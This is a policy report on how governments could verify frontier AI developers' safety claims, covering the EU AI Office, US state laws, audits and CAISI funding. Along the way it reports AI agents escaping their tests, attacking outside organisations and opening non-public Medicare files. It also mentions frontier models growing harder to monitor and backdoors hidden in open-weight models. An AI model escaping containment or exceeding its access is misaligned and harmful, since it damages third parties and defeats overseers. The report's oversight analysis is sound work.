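Even a fine of that size deters misreporting only if the company thinks it might get caught. Suppose the same developer could avoid a delay that would cost it €200 million by leaving a bad test result out of its report. If it expects a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is €60 million, so hiding the result saves it money. The chance of detection has to reach about 17 percent before reporting the result costs less. Only better checking can raise that chance, and hiring a few more testers is probably easier than getting 27 governments to agree on higher fines.

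### How to verify a safety report

If a developer reported that its safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to get its new model to help with a biological weapon, a regulator would first have to work out what the claim means. The developer may have tested an earlier version of the model, or counted an attempt as blocked when the model refused a single blunt question. UK AISI's specialists send a model thousands of prompts in search of one that works, and a safeguard that blocks 99 percent of them still lets dozens through.

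The office would then ask for the test prompts, the model's answers, the settings and the marking rules. A biologist could re-mark a random sample of 200 answers without knowing how the company had marked them. If the biologist found useful instructions in answers that the company had counted as refusals, the office would have found an error in the company's results without needing access to the model.

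Next, it would look for evidence the company didn't choose. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the office has an anonymous inbox for people who work with AI developers, and its staff can ask follow-up questions without learning who the source is. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain through a separate channel. An engineer who tells the office about an unfavourable test that the report left out could save it weeks of work.

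If doubts remain, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office hold an optional "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Before evaluating the model itself, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the text of the Act reproduced by Better Regulation, the office can evaluate the model only if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU.

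The Commission then issues a decision that lists the access it wants and sets a deadline. For this test, it should ask for the version of the model that customers get, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. It also needs somewhere safe to work. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites heise.

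The testers should first repeat the company's own test. If the same prompts give a different result, the company probably made a mistake or misreported what it found. The testers should then write new prompts. A safeguard that really blocks 99 percent of attempts should fail about three times in 300. It would fail nine or more times in fewer than one test in 200, so luck would be a poor explanation for that result. But the new prompts may be harder than the company's, which is why the testers need to repeat the original test first.

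The office would have a much harder time finding out whether the developer ran other tests and didn't report them. It could ask for a list of every evaluation and compare the list with the company's records of computing use. Staff could then ask about any large block of unexplained computing, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had hidden a test.

If the report turns out to be wrong, the Commission can require stronger safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the rules, it can keep the model off the market while it investigates.

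### What the office has done so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

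The Commission didn't say at first who had received the requests. A spokesman later reminded developers that it could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Then, in October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

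After the companies replied, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

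These are good questions, but rather basic for a regulator to be asking four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Virkkunen said that developers had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

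The office may also face a dispute over whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, and both companies' agents were being tested when they attacked outsiders. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the office won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. That reading would let the office act after an escape but gives it little basis for inspecting the test beforehand, when an engineer might have spotted the open internet connection.

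There is no public sign that the office had ordered access to a model, opened proceedings against a frontier developer or fined one by early December. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, but the Commission's requests to Apple, Google and Meta that day relied on a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

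Four months is a short time for a regulator, and starting with questions is normal. The office will also have to consider how the US government will react. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Good technical evidence would help defend a fine against OpenAI in court, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to relations with the United States.

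An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, pointed out that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing use and test results.

### Twelve weeks without a report

A regulator can do little about a problem the developer hasn't noticed, as a case in Australia shows. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident.

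OpenAI knew about the incident for between ten days and nearly six weeks, depending on the day in August, before it told the government. A strict deadline could have shortened that delay, but not the delay before OpenAI discovered the incident, because reporting deadlines generally start when a company finds out. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore miss an incident for months and still report it on time.

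Regulators could check the monitoring as well as the reports. An inspector could arrange a drill in which a trusted engineer makes an agent break its access rules 20 times in a sealed environment, without warning the monitoring team. If the company claims to catch 95 percent of such violations, it should miss about one. If it misses six or more, the claim is almost certainly false, since a company that did catch 95 percent would miss that many in only about one in 3,000 drills. But someone at the regulator has to design violations that resemble what real agents do.

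Regulators could also collect logs from organisations that run public websites. These logs may show an AI agent's intrusion that the developer never noticed, so regulators who had them wouldn't depend entirely on OpenAI or Anthropic. But an agent may look like any other visitor, so investigators may still need the developer's records to identify it.

### Who does the checking under US state laws

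American states have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier AI. Their laws and bills set similar requirements for developers but assign the checking to different people.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents | State officials receive the incident reports; no audit |
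| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Private auditors |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Voluntary certification, with some protection from lawsuits | Private organisations approved by the attorney general |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Registration of AI auditors | A state agency keeps the register and takes complaints about auditors |

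SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must write and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They can't make materially false statements about those risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is far below the EU's, and the attorney general would first need to know that a statement was false.

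Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office also receives summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. It can pass on a warning quickly, but its ordinary work doesn't prepare it to find mistakes in an assessment of a frontier model.

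The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of the events it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An agent that opened a stranger's health records without hurting anyone would probably fall outside it, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. So OpenAI could have had an incident like the Medicare one in Sacramento without having to report it under SB 53.

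New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives supervision to the Department of Financial Services. The department oversees banks and insurers, so it has experience demanding companies' records and challenging what it finds. It doesn't have the same experience with AI models, and its new office will need engineers as well as examiners. The act's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, so the department should hear from developers sooner than California does.

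Illinois went furthest by requiring an outside audit. SB 813 would have gone further in another way, by having private bodies set standards as well as check compliance. Certification would have given developers some legal protection, and so a reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 dealt with the simpler problem that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. A public register shows who is in the business and gives people somewhere to complain, but it doesn't show whether an auditor is any good.

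### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight.

The accord borrows from how large companies handle their accounts. Managers set up controls, such as a rule that two people must approve the release of a model. The auditor checks whether staff follow them, and board members who don't run the company day to day hear about any problems. This can work well inside a company whose directors want to know the truth. They can ask questions that no regulator has thought of, and can dismiss a chief executive.

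But the accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it. A company that dropped its auditor would break no law, although the Federal Trade Commission might argue that it had misled the public with its promise. Financial accounts, by contrast, must follow detailed rules that a company's managers didn't write, and the law punishes false accounts. Frontier AI has no such rules. An auditor who finds that a developer followed its own controls hasn't shown that the controls were adequate. OpenAI's agents escaped partly because nobody had foreseen how they would communicate, and a careful check of existing procedures could easily have missed that.

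### Should private auditors do the work?

Private audit firms can charge their clients enough to offer salaries that compete with those at frontier developers. They can also hire without a citizenship rule or a budget vote. Five states that each wanted an expert on biological weapons would struggle to find five, but one firm could employ a single expert to serve them all. An auditor that visits several developers may also notice when one does something much worse than the others.

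The main objection is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes a damning report may lose the contract, as well as work from other developers who hear about it. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, with which it also runs a joint business, has already raised this concern.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described an experiment with 473 factories. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as meeting the standard when it didn't, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

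This is encouraging for private audits because it suggests that incentives matter more than whether the auditor is public or private. A state could copy the design by having developers pay into a fund and assigning the auditors itself. Frontier AI is a harder case, though. Hundreds of firms can measure smoke from a chimney, but only a handful can evaluate a frontier model, so random assignment may have few auditors to draw from. Evaluation results may also be less consistent. Two engineers measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers, but two competent evaluators may get different results from the same model because one built better scaffolding.

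The repeated measurements matter as much as the payments, and they require people who work for the state. Suppose five of the 50 tests in an audit are badly wrong. If state engineers repeat five tests chosen at random, they have a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the bad ones. If they repeat ten, the chance rises to 69 percent. At those odds, they would soon catch a careless auditor. A state can therefore leave most testing to private firms, but it needs a small team that can redo some of it and has the legal right to use the model.

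Without such a team, officials can check that the audit arrived on time, that the auditor signed it and that it covers the topics in the law. They can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, because both will probably contain long tables and a list of minor recommendations. An audit requirement could then do harm, because a ministry or hospital that wants to buy the model may take the auditor's signature as proof that somebody in government has checked the model.

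## What would give governments enough expertise, and what would it cost?

A government team that can repeat some of an auditor's tests needs salaries, computers and a legal right to use the model. American proposals for such a team mostly build on CAISI, which had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. Proposed budgets range from $20 million to $155 million a year, depending mainly on how much testing CAISI would do itself.

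### A larger CAISI

IFP priced two versions of CAISI. A "limited" one, at $26 million a year, would run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards. An "equipped" one, at $84 million, would do everything the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it. Its largest item is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the industry.

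IFP's cost formula implies about 185 staff for the equipped version and $5.7 million for computing. That would pay for about seven thorough cyber evaluations at $800,000 each. IFP expects the staff who build the tests to move on to running them, because it thinks a finished test can last for many years. That looks optimistic, because the best scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, and officials can't use a test that nearly every model passes to spot risks in the next one.

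The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Over five years, the total would be $490 million to $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for IFP's equipped version.

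Unlike IFP, the Federation wants a highly secure computing facility, cut off from outside networks, where CAISI could hold the weights of closed models. Some tests require the weights, and whoever stores them becomes a target for foreign spies. With the weights on its own machines, CAISI wouldn't have to worry about a developer rationing its computing power or watching its tests. The Federation hopes for full capacity in early 2027, about 18 months after the start. That seems too soon, since the Federation also says this level of security requires new research.

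| Proposal | Cost per year | Weakness it would repair | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | CAISI has no permanent legal basis | Most in-depth testing |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Too few staff for regular tests of new models | Most work with companies and other countries |
| IFP, equipped version | $84 million | CAISI can't do all the work it has been given | Most tests of general ability; some security research |
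| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million, for three years | No permanent basis; nobody has to check developers | Audits, by licensed private organisations |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus set-up | Nowhere safe to test closed models' weights | Computing for less sensitive tests, at national laboratories |

The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act is less than the $27 million the president requested for CAISI for 2027. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to end the cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, but withdrew both. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising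 more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is currently that amount. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

The administration could increase CAISI's funding without a new law. IFP says NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of the flexible part, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. This would bring in only small sums, but a department such as Veterans Affairs could then hire government testers for an important purchase.

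### Licensing private verifiers

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. In July they moved its rules on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether they control catastrophic risks adequately. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and a developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

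Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make.

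The threat of losing its licence would partly offset a verifier's wish to please the company that hires it. But the threat is weak if only three or four organisations can do the work, because an official who revokes one licence may leave a developer with nobody to check it. The Under Secretary must also find that "every element" of an applicant's testing plan is adequate before granting a licence. Expert panels can advise on this, but someone in government has to understand the advice. Licensing private verifiers therefore reduces the number of testers the government needs, but it still needs some.

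The bill has another technical weakness. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

### The bills in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the Great American AI Act was split into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

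| Bill | Provision on expertise or authority | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law | Approved in committee in June; no reported floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory review by the National Security Agency (NSA) | In committee since November |
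| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Puts CAISI into law; widens hiring powers | Introduced in February |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars Chinese open-weight models from government devices | In committee since October |

The House Science Committee approved the CAISI bill 29–0, so money for testing has support in both parties. Obernolte had hoped to combine the 11 bills for a House vote in December. Combining them would tie that money to a much more bitter argument over whether federal rules should override state laws on frontier AI.

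Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In November Trahan outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

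### Cheaper help for buyers

Funding CAISI would not by itself help a benefits office write better requirements. Two current proposals would give agencies expert help. Scott Wiener, a congressman-elect from California, wants to revive the U.S. Digital Service to advise agencies on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The BRIDGE AI Act, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, a shared team of 40 would cost $14 million a year. Agencies would still need their own staff to explain the work and to oversee vendors after the team left.

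Common contract terms would cost much less. A team of six lawyers and engineers could build on GSA's October clause and maintain a good set for about $2 million a year. They could add price limits for renewals, which the one-dollar deals lacked. But agencies would still have to notice when a vendor breaks the terms.

A platform such as USAi, where suppliers are interchangeable, makes it cheaper to switch between them. In the earlier example, where switching cost $3 million, the existing supplier could charge two and a half times its rival's price. If a common platform cut that cost to $1 million, the supplier could charge only one and a half times as much as its rival. The agency would still have to choose among the same few developers and retest its work when it switched models.

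Agencies could also pool their test cases. Labelling a set of 2,300 cases at $25 each costs $57,500, so sets for 50 common government tasks would cost about $2.9 million. Caseworkers would have to supply the right answers, and an agency with unusual cases would need to add those to the set. The draft Great American AI Act included a related programme in which public and private laboratories would evaluate AI together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

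On these rough assumptions, the team, the contract terms and the test sets would together cost about $19 million in the first year. That is less than 0.02 percent of federal IT spending, so cost is a poor reason not to try them.

### Models that a government runs itself

A government agency can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The model then stays as the agency tested it until the agency changes it. Test questions never reach a vendor, and nobody can withdraw the model during a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

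Running a model on rented servers isn't necessarily cheaper than paying for tokens. The agency with 10,000 staff pays $1.04 million a year for its chatbot's tokens after a 40 percent discount. If it needed four rented servers, each with eight of the specialised chips that run AI models (GPUs), at $2.50 per chip per hour, the servers would cost about $700,000 a year. Two engineers to look after them would cost another $700,000, bringing the total to $1.4 million. Five such agencies that shared four engineers would pay about $4.9 million, slightly less than the $5.2 million they would spend on tokens. These prices are illustrative, and the model would also have to be good enough for the work.

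An agency that downloads a model would take on jobs that the developer normally does, such as filtering dangerous requests and fixing security faults. The model's weights can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. IFP calls testing for backdoors an open research problem, so the agency has to place some trust in whoever trained the model.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai make many of the strongest open-weight models. The China FIREWALL Act would bar these models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A ban is reasonable for sensitive work because backdoors are hard to find, but it would also leave agencies dependent on American companies' willingness to keep publishing weights.

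For most civilian offices, the best use of an open-weight model is probably as a tested fallback. It doesn't have to match Claude or ChatGPT. If it can do most of an office's routine work, the office can refuse a bad renewal price and keep using AI. The government would still depend on outside developers to train the model and for every improvement to it.

### What the law could add

CAISI exists because successive administrations chose to have it. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte argued that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency. A permanent mandate might also attract people who don't want to join an office that could disappear. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports putting CAISI into law but thinks it should concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. A mandate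 that narrow could protect CAISI from abolition but make it less useful for testing.

A mandate also wouldn't make anyone listen to CAISI. The Federation therefore proposes making CAISI's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the power to send them urgent warnings. Under that arrangement, the White House would almost certainly have heard from CAISI before deciding on Mythos, though it could still have ignored the advice.

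The American AI Security Act would go further by making access compulsory. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give it to the NSA, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, told a Washington audience that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

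The main argument against compulsion is that it delays useful products and may replace willing cooperation with legal caution. Staffing is also a problem. If ten developers each released four covered models a year and every review took 30 days, the NSA would have three or four reviews under way at any time. With eight people on each, that would occupy about 26 people. If developers also made two substantial changes to each model and each change needed its own review, the number of reviews would triple and the NSA would need nearly 80 people. The bill lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so with too few testers the review would do little except delay releases.

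The FRONTIER Act takes a narrower approach. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either in court. These limits protect companies from decisions as opaque as the ones on Mythos and GPT-5.6. But the danger might be hard to prove in time, and Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, wants the government to be able to act earlier. Trahan's rewrite would let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

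Some lawmakers want to move CAISI as well. The draft Great American AI Act would have taken it out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, where it would have licensed the verifiers. Transformer reports that members of Congress have also discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments. Commerce's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with a leading American product. Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets.

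The case for keeping CAISI at NIST is that companies already cooperate with it and that NIST has a long record of writing technical standards that industry accepts. A security department would probably publish even less than CAISI does now, and a move would take up managers' time for a year or more. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only order a study of whether to move CAISI, which seems sensible while CAISI has so few staff.

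### Can a government keep up with the companies?

No proposed budget comes close to what developers spend. The strictest rules in the FRONTIER Act apply to companies that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI over three years. A company that barely qualified would spend about $3.3 billion a year, 40 times the cost of IFP's equipped CAISI, and the largest developers are far above that threshold. Venture capitalists alone put about $194 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

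Matching the companies' pay would be just as unrealistic with the sums being considered in Congress. Technical staff at the leading developers can earn more than $1 million a year, so 20 of them would use up the $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act. IFP's plan assumes most staff would be paid at the top of the ordinary federal scale. UK AISI has recruited excellent people on similar terms, but to grow to 185 staff, CAISI would have to find far more people willing to take such a pay cut.

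The usual reply is that a government doesn't need to match AI developers, because checking a model takes fewer resources than building one. This is clearly true of computing power. The Federation cites an estimate that a cluster to evaluate frontier models would need 128 to 512 GPUs. Meta trained one of its Llama models on 16,000, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 when the Federation wrote. At $2.50 an hour each, 512 GPUs would cost about $11 million a year to rent, though a facility secure enough for secret weights would cost far more.

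The advantage is smaller for other parts of the work. A biologist can re-mark a sample of a company's test answers in a few days, and an engineer can quickly confirm that a reported attack works, but it takes much longer to discover an unreported attack or to find out how much a model can do with good scaffolding and a large token budget. Those jobs also become more expensive as models take on longer tasks. A government institute also has to understand every developer's models, while each developer mainly has to understand its own.

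Governments don't need as many people or chips as the companies have, but some of their testers need to be about as skilled as the companies' own and know roughly what the company knows about the model. Governments can pay for the skill, within limits. For a closed model, the information has to come from the developer, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Even with $155 million, CAISI could know less about an unreleased model if it had no right of access than a small team with that right.

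### Capture and political pressure

Outsiders would also have more reason to try to influence a larger institute, and the way Congress funds it might make that easier. The EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. IFP would use the foundation for fellowships and partnerships and keep CAISI's core work publicly funded, but the Federation suggests that it could also help if Congress provided too little money. If developers' donations paid for tests of their own models, CAISI would have much the same conflict of interest as a private auditor paid by its client.

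Companies influence both the rules and the people who apply them. Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so federal rules modelled on those laws would meet less resistance. The companies' engineers know which requirements are workable, and legislators should listen to them. But legislators without their own experts may not notice when a requirement that the companies call workable is one they already meet.

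Some of the bills contain partial protections. The Senate's CAISI bill requires audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

Political pressure is harder to prevent. The White House has already removed one CAISI director and stopped the centre from publishing, and a bigger budget would have prevented neither. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary who oversees the verifiers, so a secretary who disliked their findings might choose someone more agreeable. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish, with exceptions for real security risks, would help more than extra staff. Keeping some experts elsewhere, for example at GAO and in the states, would also help,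 because one official couldn't silence them all.

### Could AI do the checking?

AI tools may let small teams check much more. In the investigation at OpenAI, for example, AI agents read most of the transcripts. But those agents ran on OpenAI's own model, within limits the company set.

A government could reduce this dependence by having a rival's model do the reading, or an open-weight model on its own computers. But models trained on similar material may overlook the same things, so people still have to check a sample of the excerpts that the model clears. If 1 percent of those excerpts contained misbehaviour, a team that read 300 of them at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 3 percent.

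Developers have the same AI tools, often months before anyone else, and use them to build and change models faster. A government team that doubles its output with AI will still fall behind if it has three times as many models to test. AI would help the team most with repetitive work, such as rerunning a benefits office's 680 claims after every update. The team would still need people to decide what to look for and to recognise when the AI was wrong.
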